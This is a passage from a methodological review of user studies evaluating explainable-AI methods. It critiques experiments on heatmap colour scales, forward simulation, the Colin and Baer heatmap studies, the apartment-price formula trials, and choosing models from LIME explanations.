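Average accuracy was 51.4%. Workers accepted 70% of the correct classifications and 67% of the wrong ones, so they could barely tell the two apart, yet their average confidence was 73%. Labarta and colleagues conclude that colour scales affect how people experience a heatmap but not how well they perform. A task on which almost everyone is guessing is a poor test of whether colour scales affect performance, because a clearer scale can't help if the heatmap contains little useful information. The published tests also compare people with and without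 impairments under each scale, rather than comparing the scales with each other.

People with impairments were less confident, found the task harder and felt less efficient. Each gap is the chance that a randomly chosen person without an impairment gives a more favourable answer than a person with one, minus the chance of the reverse. For efficiency, the gap was 0.25 with BWR, 0.52 with Cividis and 0.69 with Coolwarm. Cividis thus seemed to do worse than BWR, an ordinary scale, for the people it should help.

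This result may be less reliable than it looks. With Cividis, the two groups' confidence differed by 0.46, with a published p-value of 0.0016. With 377 people in one group and 78 in the other, a gap that large should give a p-value below one in a billion. The published value fits groups about a quarter of that size, so the estimates for Cividis and Coolwarm probably come from much less data than the estimate for BWR. The impaired group also combined people with colour blindness and people with low vision, and a colour scale designed for one condition may not help much with the other.

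### A common format or each explainer's own

Researchers can avoid many of these problems by showing every explainer in the same format, as the fraud studies did with their six-line list and *Rethinking XAI Evaluation* did with its bar chart. A common format had few drawbacks in the Shapley study because all eight versions produce the same kind of number.

A shared format loses more information when explainers produce different kinds of output. A prototype explanation shows similar examples from the training images, which can't be turned into a heatmap, so comparing it with a heatmap explanation also compares two formats. Even explainers that produce similar numbers can lose information. For example, SHAP's *waterfall plot* draws the contributions as a series of steps from the model's average output to its output for the case being explained, and a list of the top six features can't show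 all the steps.

A common format can also suit one explainer better than the others. *MorphoSHAP* (2026) introduces an explainer that marks a blob of the image and compares it with three that score pixels. In one task, people named an object from the visible part of a picture. For each pixel-scoring explainer, the researchers kept the highest-scoring pixels until they covered the same area as MorphoSHAP's blob. This stops any explainer from winning by revealing more of the picture, but the area shown for all four still depends on MorphoSHAP's output.

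When each explainer keeps its own format, user feedback can again reflect how the explanation is drawn. In *The explanation dialogues* (2025), experts discussed what explanations should offer under the EU's data protection law. They found SHAP's plot confusing, and one thought plain text would be easier for consumers to understand. A designer could fix this problem with the chart without changing the explainer.

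Kaufman and colleagues measured how much such charts matter. Each of 438 people, most without expertise in machine learning, saw a loan model's decisions in one of six displays. The displays used the same contribution values and feature order wherever possible, so LIME's display, for example, did not contain LIME's own results.

| Display | Comprehension score | Trust score |
|---|---|---|
| LIME | 41.2 | 50.2 |
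| SHAP waterfall plot | 39.7 | 52.0 |
| SHAP force plot | 38.7 | 45.8 |
| ELI5 (coloured table) | 36.3 | 51.4 |
| Ceteris-paribus profiles (a graph for each feature) | 23.9 | 58.3 |
| Anchors (if-then rules) | 23.0 | 53.9 |

The two SHAP plots contain the same information, which the force plot packs into a single bar. Even so, average trust differed by six points between them. Kaufman and colleagues do not report a separate test of that pair, but trust differed significantly across the six displays (p = 0.03).

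A company that ranked these displays by trust would have chosen the one that best concealed the model's discrimination against women. The model approved loans for 24% of men and 1.4% of women in a test set. People trusted it most when they saw ceteris-paribus profiles, which left them to work out each feature's influence from graphs. When the researchers added explicit values for each feature's influence, comprehension rose by 0.68 standard deviations and trust fell by 0.26.

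The comprehension scores are also biased. The questions were about which feature mattered most and which way each feature pushed the decision. Four of the displays show this directly, but ceteris-paribus profiles and Anchors have other purposes, as the researchers acknowledge for the profiles. Using the same questions for every explainer can therefore put some at a disadvantage, just as using the same format can.

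A stricter experiment would test every explainer in both a common format and its own. With three explainers and a control arm that shows only the model's output, this takes seven arms, the same number as in the second fraud experiment. If the explainers rank the same in both formats, the differences in their results probably come from the explainers themselves. If the ranking changes, the researchers can only rank combinations of explainer and format.

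## Predicting a model's output from its explanation

In forward simulation, people predict a model's output, which tests whether an explanation has taught them anything about the model. Ratings and choices show only how people respond to the explanation. For several years the main evidence from forward simulation came from an experiment with images, in which explanations helped people with two tasks but not with a third. In 2026 another experiment varied the accuracy of the explanations, and many participants learned little even from fully accurate ones.

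### Keeping the answer out of the explanation

In the version that Doshi-Velez and Kim proposed, the person sees the explanation while predicting the model's output. But many explanations contain the answer, so a person can copy it without understanding anything, and an explainer that only printed the model's output would get a perfect score. LIME, for instance, produces an estimate of the model's prediction.

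Researchers therefore split the task into phases. In the learning phase, people study cases with the model's outputs, and some groups also see explanations. In the evaluation phase, they predict the outputs for new cases. *ConSim* (2025) adds an initial phase that describes the task and may include a general explanation of the model. A fraud analyst might study 20 payments with their scores and six-line explanations, then guess the scores of 20 new payments from the payment details alone. The analyst can do this well only by learning general patterns, such as how much a mismatched address usually adds to the score.

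A second problem is that people may give the correct label instead of predicting the model's output. If a model labels 90% of dog pictures correctly, anyone who can recognise a dog will correctly predict its output for 90% of them. To prevent this, researchers choose test cases so that the model is wrong on half of them. With two possible labels, a person who always gives the correct one then scores 50%.

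Hase and Bansal (2020), in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, combined these safeguards with a baseline round in which people saw no explanations. They tested five explainers with 32 students, using film reviews and records of people's incomes. Besides forward simulation, they ran *counterfactual simulation*, in which a person sees a case, the model's output and an explanation, then predicts the output for an altered version of the case. LIME raised students' accuracy on the income data by 11 percentage points (p = 0.014), and an explainer that shows similar known cases raised accuracy on altered cases by 10 points (p = 0.032). These were the only two results significant at the 5% level among the 20 overlapping comparisons in the paper's two main tables, and chance alone would produce about one. In forward simulation alone, no explainer had a significant effect.

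The students always predicted the same cases first without explanations and then with them, so practice could account for part of any improvement.

### Huskies, leaves and foxes

Colin, Fel and colleagues (2021), in *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand*, avoided the practice problem by placing each person in only one arm. They gathered data from 1,150 online workers, and their main analyses cover 723 people who passed a practice task, a quiz and hidden attention checks. In each of three tasks, people predicted which of two labels an image model would choose:

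- **Husky or wolf.** The model had learned to rely on the background, such as snow or grass, instead of the animal. It was wrong on half the images that people saw.
- **Leaves.** The model distinguished two plant families whose leaves laypeople cannot tell apart by shape. It seemed to rely on fine details such as veins and edges.
- **Kit fox or red fox.** The researchers chose this pair because the model, a standard image classifier, often confused the two. Again it was wrong on half the images.

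In each of three rounds, people studied five images with the model's labels, then predicted its labels for seven new images without any explanation. That round's five training images stayed available during the test, so people did not have to memorise them.

Each task had eight arms of about 30 people. Six arms used different explainers, all of which produce heatmaps. The control arm had no explanation. The last arm used a placebo, a map of the areas that naturally catch the eye, which software calculates from the image without using the model.

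The researchers scored each explainer with a ratio they call *Utility-K*:

Utility-K = P(ψ⁽ᴷ⁾(x) = f(x)) / P(ψ⁽⁰⁾(x) = f(x))

Here *f*(*x*) is the model's label for a new image *x*, and ψ⁽ᴷ⁾(*x*) is the prediction of a person who studied *K* images with explanations. The prediction ψ⁽⁰⁾(*x*) comes from a person who studied the same *K* images without explanations.

After the first five husky and wolf images, people who had seen Grad-CAM heatmaps correctly predicted 77.6% of the model's labels, and people in the control group predicted 55.7%. Utility-5 is the ratio of these accuracies, 77.6/55.7 = 1.39. The ratio was 1.29 after ten images and 1.34 after fifteen. The researchers combine the three results into an overall Utility score of 1.34 for Grad-CAM.

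The table gives average accuracy over the three tests, with the overall Utility in brackets.

| What people saw while learning | Husky or wolf | Leaves | Foxes |
|---|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 61.6% | 75.2% | 59.9% |
| Placebo map | 58.6% (0.95) | 76.7% (1.02) | 56.1% (0.94) |
| Saliency | 65.6% (1.06) | 84.8% (1.13) | 60.0% (1.00) |
| Gradient × Input | 65.7% (1.06) | 79.6% (1.05) | 56.7% (0.95) |
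| Integrated Gradients | 71.1% (1.15) | 83.4% (1.11) | 58.7% (0.98) |
| SmoothGrad | 74.0% (1.20) | 85.0% (1.13) | 55.6% (0.93) |
| Occlusion | 74.9% (1.22) | 82.6% (1.10) | 55.4% (0.92) |
| Grad-CAM | 82.5% (1.34) | 82.6% (1.10) | 53.7% (0.90) |

"Saliency" here means the plain derivative maps that Simonyan and colleagues introduced. Occlusion covers one patch of the image at a time and records how the model's output changes.

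On huskies and wolves, Grad-CAM, Occlusion and SmoothGrad were significantly better than no explanation. On leaves, Saliency, SmoothGrad and Integrated Gradients were significantly better. No explainer helped on foxes.

Colin and colleagues call SmoothGrad the most useful explainer because it helped in both tasks where explanations worked. But Grad-CAM beat it by more than eight points on the husky task, and five of the six explainers were within 2.4 points of one another on the leaf task. With about 30 people per group, chance could easily produce a 2.4-point gap.

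The change in ranking between tasks is more informative than the overall winner. Colin and colleagues suggest that the ranking depends on the size of the features the model uses. Grad-CAM highlights broad regions, which suits a patch of snow but blurs the veins of a leaf. Saliency marks single pixels, so it can pick out a vein but shows a snowy background as scattered dots. If they are right, choosing the best explainer requires already knowing some of what it was meant to reveal about the model.

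The Utility score also makes tasks hard to compare. People in the control arm correctly predicted 75.2% of the leaf labels, so even perfect predictions would give a Utility of only 100/75.2 = 1.33. That is less than Grad-CAM achieved on huskies with 82.5% accuracy.

The researchers conclude from the placebo results that a wrong explanation is worse than none. The evidence is weak, because people did slightly worse with the placebo on two tasks and slightly better on the third, and the researchers report no significant difference.

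### Why heatmaps failed on the foxes

Colin and colleagues considered three explanations for the failure. One was that the heatmaps of foxes were less faithful, but faithfulness metrics showed no sign of this. Another was that the heatmaps were too complicated, but their complexity, which the researchers estimated by how well an image file compressed, was also unremarkable.

The third explanation fits best. A heatmap can show that the model uses the ears without showing whether it responds to long ears or pointed ones. This hardly matters when the highlighted areas of two classes look very different, as snow and grass do. The highlighted areas of the two foxes looked much alike, according to a computed measure of visual similarity. Across all tasks and explainers, Utility was lower when this similarity was higher. However, this pattern is based on only three tasks, which differed in many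 other ways.

On the two tasks where explanations helped, the explainers with the best faithfulness scores tended to be the least useful. Colin and colleagues warn that focusing on faithfulness may make explanations less useful. Their experiment can't establish this, because the more faithful explainers they tested might also have produced noisier or finer maps. To find out whether faithfulness helps people, researchers would have to vary it and hold everything else constant.

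### Heatmaps with a known error

In *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?*, Baer, Zhang and colleagues (2026) did this by inventing both the model and the explanations. They generated 200-point curves from a random walk, in which each point moves a small random distance up or down from the last. They added a 30-point peak (class A) or valley (class B) at a random place in each curve, and presented the classes as the decisions of an AI.

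The random walk produces peaks and valleys about as large as the added ones, so a person can't easily tell which one matters. A heatmap on the curve marked the relevant stretch. In one arm, it covered the added peak or valley completely. In the other three, the researchers shifted it left or right so that 85%, 70% or 55% of it overlapped. They applied the same kind of noise and smoothing in every arm to make the heatmaps resemble real feature attributions.

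The 200 participants, all with at least a bachelor's degree, predicted the AI's class for 20 curves and saw the right answer after each. They then predicted it for 20 more without feedback. Unlike Colin and colleagues, the researchers left the explanation on the screen during the test. The explanation could not reveal the answer, because the position of the heatmap did not depend on the class. Participants still had to work out that peaks meant A and valleys meant B.

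| Overlap with the true region | People | Mean accuracy | Standard deviation | Named the right rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 51 | 0.690 | 0.237 | 14 |
| 85% | 51 | 0.625 | 0.179 | 17 |
| 70% | 50 | 0.544 | 0.131 | 4 |
| 55% | 48 | 0.525 | 0.125 | 2 |

Guessing would give an accuracy of 0.50. Accuracy was significantly lower with 70% or 55% overlap than with 100%, and significantly lower with 70% than with 85%. This is the clearest evidence from these experiments that faithfulness affects what people learn.

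People may have done so badly, even though more than half of the highlighted area was still correct, because the shifts made the two classes look alike. A heatmap shifted to the left of a peak covers mainly the rising side, and so does one shifted to the right of a valley. A person who looks only at the highlighted stretch then sees a rise in both cases, though one belongs to class A and the other to class B.

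### Ruling out a large drop

A *non-inferiority test* helps to tell a negligible drop from one that the study was too small to detect. Researchers first decide how large a drop would matter. Baer and colleagues chose 10 percentage points, or two extra errors in 20 predictions. They then ran two tests on each pair of arms:

t₀ = d / SE  and  t_Δ = (d + Δ) / SE

Here *d* is the mean accuracy with less overlap minus the mean accuracy with more overlap, SE is the standard error of that difference, and Δ is 0.10. If t₀ is below about −1.66, accuracy fell significantly. If t_Δ is above about 1.66, any fall was smaller than 10 percentage points.

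For 55% against 70% overlap, *d* is −0.019 and SE is 0.026. The fall is not significant (t₀ is about −0.7), and a t_Δ of about 3.1 rules out a fall of 10 points.

For 85% against 100%, *d* is −0.066 and SE is 0.042, so t₀ is about −1.6 (p = 0.059) and t_Δ is about 0.8 (p = 0.206). Neither test is significant. The 95% confidence interval runs from a drop of 14.8 points to a rise of 1.7, so the loss of accuracy could be serious or nonexistent. This matters because differences of this size are plausible between real explainers.

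The researchers planned for a standard deviation of 0.173, but with full overlap it was 0.237. Given the spread they found, they would have needed about 125 people per arm for an 80% chance of detecting a true drop of 6.6 points.

A gradual decline explains the average accuracies as well as a threshold does. Baer and colleagues think the results point to a threshold, somewhere between 100% and 70% overlap, below which explanations stop helping. But people who understand nothing can still score about 0.50 by guessing, so even a gradual decline would level off near there. If accuracy fell by about seven points per step, it would go from 0.69 to 0.62 to 0.54 and then have almost no room to fall. The observed averages are close to this.

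### People who learned and people who did not

Few people scored near the 0.690 average for fully correct heatmaps. Of the 51 people in that arm, 23 predicted at least 16 of the 20 classes correctly, which would happen less than 1% of the time by guessing. Many of the other 28 stayed near chance. If those 28 had averaged exactly 0.50, the successful group would have averaged 0.92. With 70% or 55% overlap, nobody got more than 15 right. Poor explanations mainly reduced the number of people who worked out the rule, rather than making everyone slightly worse.

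It is unclear why more than half the people did not do well with perfect explanations. When the researchers asked what pattern the AI used, 23 people across all arms described only the heatmap, saying, for example, that the AI focused on the "hot areas". They may never have realised that they should look at the curve underneath. Rawshan, Wang and Lim (2026) studied such questions more directly for data in tables. They asked people how they reasoned when predicting an AI's decisions, then built computer models of those strategies.

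Of the 23 people who predicted well with fully correct heatmaps, only 12 named the right rule afterwards. Nine named a wrong one, such as the overall trend of the curve, and two reported no pattern. The other 11 may have learned to link a shape with a class without being able to describe it. The researchers had only a few written words to judge by, so some people may also have meant the right rule but worded it badly.

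With 85% overlap, the mismatch was reversed. Seventeen people named the right rule, more than in any other arm, but nine of them scored below 0.80. Knowing that peaks and valleys matter doesn't help much if the heatmap is slightly off and the curve has several of each.

People's sense of understanding was a poor guide to how well they could predict the model's output. With fully correct heatmaps, 59% agreed that they understood how the AI worked. With 55% overlap, 37% still agreed, although that group's predictions were barely above chance. Ratings correlated with accuracy only when explanations were fully correct (0.28 to 0.43, depending on the question).

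In the two worst arms, that finding is weak evidence about the ratings. Guessing on 20 curves would produce a standard deviation of 0.11 in accuracy, so most of the spread in those arms (0.13 and 0.12) was luck, which no rating could predict. The arm with 85% overlap is better evidence because accuracy varied more than luck would explain, and most of the ratings were still almost unrelated to it.

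Because nobody trained a model or ran an explainer, the researchers knew exactly how wrong each heatmap was. But a shifted block is only one kind of error. Real explainers may highlight several places or miss the same feature every time, and real models rarely follow a rule as simple as "peak or valley". The imaginary AI was also always right, so a faithful heatmap always highlighted the true reason for the class. With the husky model, a faithful heatmap highlights the snow, which people may find harder to accept.

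The study also had no arm without a heatmap. People with 55% overlap might have done just as badly with no explanation, or the heatmap might have drawn them away from a peak they would otherwise have noticed.

### Can people predict a model and still misuse it?

Critics of forward simulation argue that it is not sufficient, because a person may predict a model's output well but still use the model badly. The best evidence comes from *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018). In its first experiment, 1,250 online workers, most of them helped by a model, estimated the prices of New York apartments. The model used either two features or eight, and people either saw its formula or did not. It gave the same prices in all four of these conditions, except for one deliberately unusual apartment. For each apartment, people guessed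 the model's price, saw it, and then gave their own estimate.

People who saw the two-feature formula were the best at predicting the model's output. But on ordinary apartments they followed the model's predictions no more closely than people who saw eight features and no formula (p = 0.5), although following them would have improved their estimates. The researchers also invented an apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms. The model's price for it was far too high because the model added $350,000 for each bathroom. People who could see the formula corrected this mistake less than people who could not (p = 0.003). A repeat of the experiment with 750 people and lower prices had the same results.

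The cause seems to have been too much information. In a later experiment, the disadvantage of seeing the formula essentially disappeared when the apartment was labeled as unusual on the screen.

Still, the two abilities were somewhat related. Of the four groups, people who saw the eight-feature formula were the worst both at predicting the model and at estimating prices themselves. The researchers noticed this pattern only after seeing the results, so it is weaker evidence than the comparisons they had planned.

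*Machine Explanations and Human Understanding* (Chen, 2022) offers a theoretical reason for the gap. The right answer to a case, the model's answer and the model's error are three different things to understand. An analyst who can predict that the model will score a payment 560 still doesn't know whether the payment is fraudulent. Chen argues that explanations alone can improve people's grasp of the model's answers, but can improve their grasp of its errors only when combined with their own intuitions about the task.

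### Can people use a model without predicting it?

The other objection is that forward simulation is not *necessary*. An experienced analyst may overrule a score because of information the model did not have, without knowing how the model produced the score.

*Study on the Helpfulness of Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (Labarta, Kulicheva and colleagues, 2024) tested a skill closer to predicting a model's output. The 139 participants, many of them from a Berlin university, saw pictures with the true label and an explanation but without the model's label. They judged whether the model had labeled each picture correctly, which it had for half of them. Five of the six explainers produced heatmaps, and the sixth showed only how confident the model was in its top three choices.

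| Explainer | Overall accuracy | Right outputs accepted | Wrong outputs rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence scores | 69.8% | 75.2% | 64.4% |
| Grad-CAM | 60.3% | 78.4% | 42.1% |
| LRP | 58.3% | 74.8% | 41.7% |
| SHAP | 55.8% | 33.5% | 78.1% |
| LIME | 54.5% | 59.0% | 50.0% |
| Integrated Gradients | 53.2% | 56.1% | 50.4% |

Confidence scores were significantly better than every heatmap, although they do not show which features the model used. People can evidently judge a model's outputs without learning how it works.

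The researchers conclude that SHAP was the best at making people question the model. But people who saw SHAP heatmaps also rejected two thirds of the correct outputs, so the heatmaps made them suspicious of almost all outputs. Scoring above 50% also doesn't prove that an explanation helped, because the study had no group without explanations, and people might have beaten chance by guessing that the model would fail on difficult pictures.

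### A minimum requirement?

Baer and colleagues defend forward simulation as a minimal requirement. They argue that an explanation is unlikely to improve decisions in practice if it can't help people predict a simple model's output under controlled conditions. They accept that prediction is only one part of understanding, drawing on a philosophical account by Speith and colleagues that treats understanding as a set of abilities.

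That account is an awkward basis for a minimum requirement. *In Terms of Explainability* (2026), which adopts it, counts people as understanding something if they have "one or several" of the relevant abilities, so someone who could recognise a model's mistakes but not predict its outputs would qualify. Conversely, *Explainability Is in the Mind of the Beholder* (2021) holds that reproducing a process does not necessarily mean understanding it, as a child can do long division without knowing why it works. The nine people who predicted well but named the wrong rule may be examples of this.

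*Explanations are a Means to an End* proposes judging explanations only by the decisions people make with them. It proves that an explanation adds nothing for an ideal reasoner who already has the case and the model's output, because software computes the explanation from those two. An explanation can therefore only help real people use information they already have, and their decisions show whether it did.

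Whether an explanation must at least let people predict a model's output depends on their job. An engineer who has to find out before release that a model relies on snow needs to know what it will do with new pictures, so an explanation that fails the prediction test is of little use. Fraud analysts already have the model's score and need to know when to overrule it, so they could benefit from an explanation that fails the test. Mucsányi, Kirchhof and colleagues (2023) make a similar distinction in *Trustworthy Machine Learning*. They regard the experiment by Colin and colleagues as a good test of understanding, but not of how much people trust a model or how well they can fix it.

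Prediction is appealing because it is a more demanding test than asking people whether they understand, and it needs no experts. Researchers have since extended it to explanations that language models write about themselves, as in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026). But a ranking of explainers by prediction may not hold for decisions. Buçinca, Lin and colleagues raise this concern about substitute tasks in general in *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading in Evaluating Explainable AI*. Researchers could check this by giving the same people both tasks. Analysts would predict the model's output on one set of payments, then decide a second set with the scores visible. The researchers could then see whether the explainers that produced the best predictions also led to the best decisions.

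## Choosing the better of two models from explanations

A merchant that has chosen an explainer may still have to choose between two fraud models. Companies usually pick the one that scores better on test data, but this can go wrong when the test data share a quirk with the training data. Explanations might then reveal which model depends on the quirk. In the paper that introduced LIME, Ribeiro and colleagues tested this and found that most participants picked the better model. But in that experiment and a similar one from 2025, the better model also had the more sensible explanations, so people could succeed just by picking the model whose explanations looked reasonable.

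### A higher score but a worse model

The models in the LIME experiment classified online discussion posts as being about Christianity or atheism. The posts still had their headers, and some header words appeared almost entirely in one group. "Posting" was in 22% of the training posts, and 99% of those were about atheism. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Local Interpretable Model-Agnostic Explanations (LIME)*, point out that the test posts had the same pattern, so a model could score well on them by recognising headers. Mucsányi and colleagues call such a feature a *spurious cue*, meaning that it correlates with the right answer in the dataset but does not cause it. Ordinary training does not stop a model from using it.

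The researchers trained the same kind of model twice, once on the original posts and once after removing many of the misleading features by hand. They also collected 819 web pages on each subject to test how well the models worked beyond the original posts.

| Model | Accuracy on test posts | Accuracy on web pages |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 94.0% | 57.3% |
| Cleaned | 88.6% | 69.0% |

Online workers, who knew something about religion but were not machine learning experts, then saw how both models had handled six posts. For each post, the screen showed each model's six most important words side by side. The workers chose the model they thought would do better in the real world.

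The experiment had four arms of 100 people. Two arms used LIME, and the other two used a simpler explainer that removes the most influential words one by one until the model's output changes. The posts came from either a random draw or a selection algorithm. Most people in every arm chose the cleaned model, but more did so with LIME than with the simpler explainer, and more did so with the algorithm's posts than with random ones.

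No arm of the study showed the posts and outputs without explanations, so the only baseline is the 50% expected from guessing. The workers also do not seem to have seen the test scores. An engineer who knew that one model scored 94.0% and the other 88.6% might find a few odd words in the explanations less persuasive. Although 400 people took part, they all judged the same pair of models. Ribeiro and colleagues tested many pairs only with simulated users.

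### Picking which cases to show

Reading thousands of explanations is impractical, and a small random sample can miss the problem. If 22% of posts contain "Posting", six random posts will all lack it about a quarter of the time (0.78⁶ ≈ 0.23). The selection algorithm, *submodular pick*, is designed to choose a few posts whose explanations together cover the words that most influence the model's predictions.

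It first runs LIME on every post and gives each word *j* an overall importance

I_j = √(Σ |W_ij|)

where *W_ij* is the weight of word *j* in the explanation of post *i*. The coverage of a set of posts is the total importance of all the words that appear in at least one of their explanations. Each word counts once, so a second post with the same words adds nothing.

In the made-up example below, every word in an explanation has a weight of 1. "Posting" appears three times and has an importance of √3, or 1.73. "Host" and "God" appear twice (1.41 each), and "Re" and "church" appear once (1 each).

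| Post | Words in the explanation | Coverage alone | Coverage added after choosing B |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Posting, Host | 3.15 | 0 |
| B | Posting, Host, Re | 4.15 | |
| C | Posting, God | 3.15 | 1.41 |
| D | God, church | 2.41 | 2.41 |

The algorithm first picks B, which has the highest coverage. It then picks D, which adds the most coverage to B, even though D has the lowest coverage alone. Picking one at a time does not always find the best set, but the chosen set always has at least 63% of the maximum coverage. To compare two models, the algorithm alternates between their explanations.

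The square root gives common words less of an advantage, but a word that matters in only a few cases still gets low importance. A fraud model might have a flaw that affects one payment in a thousand, and this algorithm could easily leave it out.

### Repairing the worse model

In a second experiment, online workers tried to improve the original model by deleting words. Each worker saw ten posts, each with ten highlighted words, and marked the words the model should not use. They did not know that the researchers would test the resulting model on web pages.

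Ten people each marked words, and software retrained the model separately for each person without the words they had marked. Five people then did the same for each of the ten new models, which produced 50 models, and another round produced 250. Accuracy on the web pages rose, especially when the selection algorithm had chosen the posts. A round took 3.6 minutes on average, so three people needed just under 11 minutes between them to produce a much better model.

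Over the three rounds, people deleted an average of 200 words when the algorithm chose the posts and 157 when the posts were random. Three rounds of ten posts with ten words each contain at most 300 different words, so people given the algorithm's posts deleted, on average, at least two thirds of the words they saw. A rule that deleted header words and names might have worked about as well. The experiment did not test such a rule, so it does not show how much human judgement contributed.

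### Wolves in the snow

For the third experiment, Ribeiro and colleagues deliberately trained a bad image model on 20 photographs in which every wolf stood in snow and no husky did. On 60 other photographs, it predicted "wolf" whenever there was snow or a light background at the bottom.

Twenty-seven graduate students who had taken a machine learning course saw ten predictions from a model that classified pictures as huskies or wolves. Eight were right, but the model misclassified a husky in snow and a wolf without snow. The students said whether they trusted the model and how they thought it told the animals apart, then answered again after seeing the same pictures with LIME explanations.

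| | Before explanations | After explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Trusted the model | 10 of 27 | 3 of 27 |
| Mentioned snow as a possible feature | 12 of 27 | 25 of 27 |

Some of the change may have come from seeing the pictures twice, because no group saw them again without explanations. Mentions of snow rose so much, though, that this probably does not explain all of the change. Colin and colleagues later ran their own husky and wolf task with a control group, and heatmaps helped people there too.

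The fall in trust is harder to interpret because the students never saw a good model. Someone who had become suspicious of every model would also have given the right answer, so the result doesn't show whether the students would still have trusted a good one.

### Ten trees out of 500

Lage, Ross and colleagues (2018), in *Human-in-the-Loop Interpretability Prior*, used feedback to search among hundreds of models. They wanted a model that was accurate enough and, among those, the easiest to follow. In statistical terms, they looked for the model *M* with the highest value of

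p(M | X) ∝ p(X | M) × p(M)

where *X* is the data. The first term on the right measures how well the model fits the data. The second, called the *prior*, expresses a preference between models before seeing the data. Researchers usually write the prior as a formula, for instance one that favours short decision trees. Lage and colleagues measured it with people instead. A model's score was a fixed maximum time minus the average time people took to work out its output, so quicker models scored higher. The search had five steps:

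1. Software trains 500 decision trees with varied settings, and the trees have to reach a set accuracy. The threshold was 95% for telling edible mushrooms from poisonous ones and 80% for predicting from census data whether someone earned over $50,000.
2. People take an eight-question quiz on one tree. Each question shows the tree and the details of a case, and they work out what the tree would predict.
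3. A *Gaussian process*, a statistical method that estimates unknown values from known ones nearby, predicts the response time for every untested tree and gives the uncertainty of each prediction. Two trees count as close if they rely on similar features.
4. The software picks the tree with the lowest value of μ − κσ, where μ is the predicted time, σ is its uncertainty and κ is 1.
5. People take a quiz on that tree, the software updates its predictions, and the search continues for ten rounds.

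Suppose the method predicts 20 seconds for one tree, with an uncertainty of 2, and 22 seconds for another, with an uncertainty of 6. Subtracting the uncertainties gives values of 18 and 16, so people test the second tree next. It is probably slower, but it could be much faster, and the result will also improve the predictions for similar trees. People therefore test only ten of the 500 trees.

The participants were machine learning researchers, nine for the mushroom data and seven for the census data, and each group took every quiz in its search. Response times fell as the searches went on. The search on the mushroom data ended with a tree that had the fewest nodes and the shortest paths, while the search on the census data ended with one that had the fewest features. The software had no access to these measures. Lage and colleagues suggest that what makes a model easy to follow depends on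 the data. If so, no single computed metric can replace people.

But the differences in response time were not statistically significant, and people also get faster with practice. To measure the effect of practice, the researchers had one person take the same quiz ten times. That person improved by only about two seconds, but a test of one person can't establish how much practice helps people in general.

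Online workers' times varied too much to be useful. In a pilot, 33 people averaged 31.6 seconds on one tree and 24 people averaged 30.9 seconds on another. An 80% chance of detecting a five-second difference would require about 130 people per tree. Even with the pilot's smaller groups, the researchers estimated that a full search would cost about $1,000.

This search could also have favoured a model like the original newsgroup one. Its accuracy threshold uses the same kind of held-out data that failed to reveal that model's reliance on header words. A short tree that checked a few header words might also be very quick to follow, and response time does not measure whether a model's reasons are good.

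### One price formula, shown or hidden

As the apartment experiments by Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues showed, a formula that makes a model easy to predict does not necessarily make it more useful. Their two-feature formula was

price = $350,000 × bathrooms + $1,000 × square feet − $260,000

The model predicts a price of $1,190,000 for a 750-square-foot apartment with one bedroom and two bathrooms, which actually sold for $649,000. People without the model estimated this price better than people with it, and those who could see the model's formula did worse than those who could not (p < 0.001). On ordinary apartments, the model helped whether or not people saw the formula.

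Although the models gave the same prices on ordinary apartments, people in the first experiment were slightly more confident in the two-feature model with a visible formula than in the eight-feature model without one (by 0.25 on a five-point scale, p < 0.001). This is consistent with the concern that people may think a model is better because its explanation is appealing. However, the gap was not significant when the experiment was repeated with lower prices.

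A third experiment, with 999 people, measured how far they moved towards the model. Participants first estimated every price themselves, then saw the model's price and could revise their own. Their *weight of advice* is

|final estimate − first estimate| / |model's price − first estimate|

Someone who raises their estimate from $1.0 million to $1.1 million after seeing a model price of $1.4 million has a weight of 0.25. The weight did not differ significantly between the simple visible model and the complex hidden one (p = 0.2). Seeing the formula also no longer made people worse at correcting mistakes, perhaps because they had already looked carefully at each apartment.

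Another possible reason is that participants in the earlier experiments guessed the model's price first. Those who could see the formula guessed high on the unusual apartments, which may have raised their own estimates. The experiment with on-screen warnings dropped that step, but the formula still did harm when no warning was shown, so guessing the model's price can't be the whole cause.

The researchers themselves used the formula to choose apartments on which the model would fail. An engineer looking for a model's weak points before release can use a formula in this way, but a person pricing one apartment after another may overlook the same flaw.

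### Choosing among three image models

In a more recent experiment, *Conversational Explanations*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) asked 60 people who had never taken part in explainable AI research to pick the most accurate of three image models. The models' accuracies on a standard test were 84.1%, 71.6% and 56.5%. Participants saw five images on which all three models gave the same answer, so they could tell the models apart only by their explanations.

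Each participant saw explanations from one explainer. After a first round of choices, a third of the participants spent 15 minutes rereading the material. Another third asked questions of LLaVa-1.5, a general model that can discuss images, and the rest talked to EMCEE, a version of LLaVa-1.5 that the researchers had trained to discuss explanations. Everyone then chose again. The table shows how often participants picked the most accurate model. Guessing would give 33%.

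| Explainer | Before | After rereading | After LLaVa-1.5 | After EMCEE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 79% | 84% | 84% | 92% |
| SHAP | 47% | 48% | 60% | 80% |
| LIME | 36% | 32% | 44% | 52% |
| Integrated Gradients | 21% | 24% | 28% | 44% |

The first column averages 15 people per explainer, and the other columns only five. Even so, the differences between explainers are large (p < 0.001), and people improved more with EMCEE than with rereading. How well people thought they understood an explainer again predicted their performance poorly. Before the sessions, they rated their understanding of LIME at 4.3 out of 7 and of Grad-CAM at 4.0, although they chose the right model more than twice as often with Grad-CAM.

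In all three groups, the example explanation came from the most accurate model, so people may have chosen correctly partly because they had learned to recognise its heatmaps. The group that reread the material saw the same example and hardly improved, which suggests that the conversations mattered. But questions about the example could have helped by drawing attention to how it looked.

A more basic limitation is that Zhang and colleagues deliberately picked images on which the more accurate models had more reasonable explanations. They wanted to test whether people understood the explanations, not whether explanations identify good models. Their results therefore don't show that a company should choose models this way.

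### When the better model looks worse

Suppose criminals use a program that sends payments at the same second of every minute. One fraud model has learned this pattern, and its explanation lists the seconds in the timestamp as the top reason. A second model has not learned it, and its explanation lists mismatched addresses. The first model catches more fraud, but most analysts would choose the second because the seconds in a timestamp seem like an absurd reason. A more faithful explainer would make this mistake more likely because it would show the odd reason more clearly.

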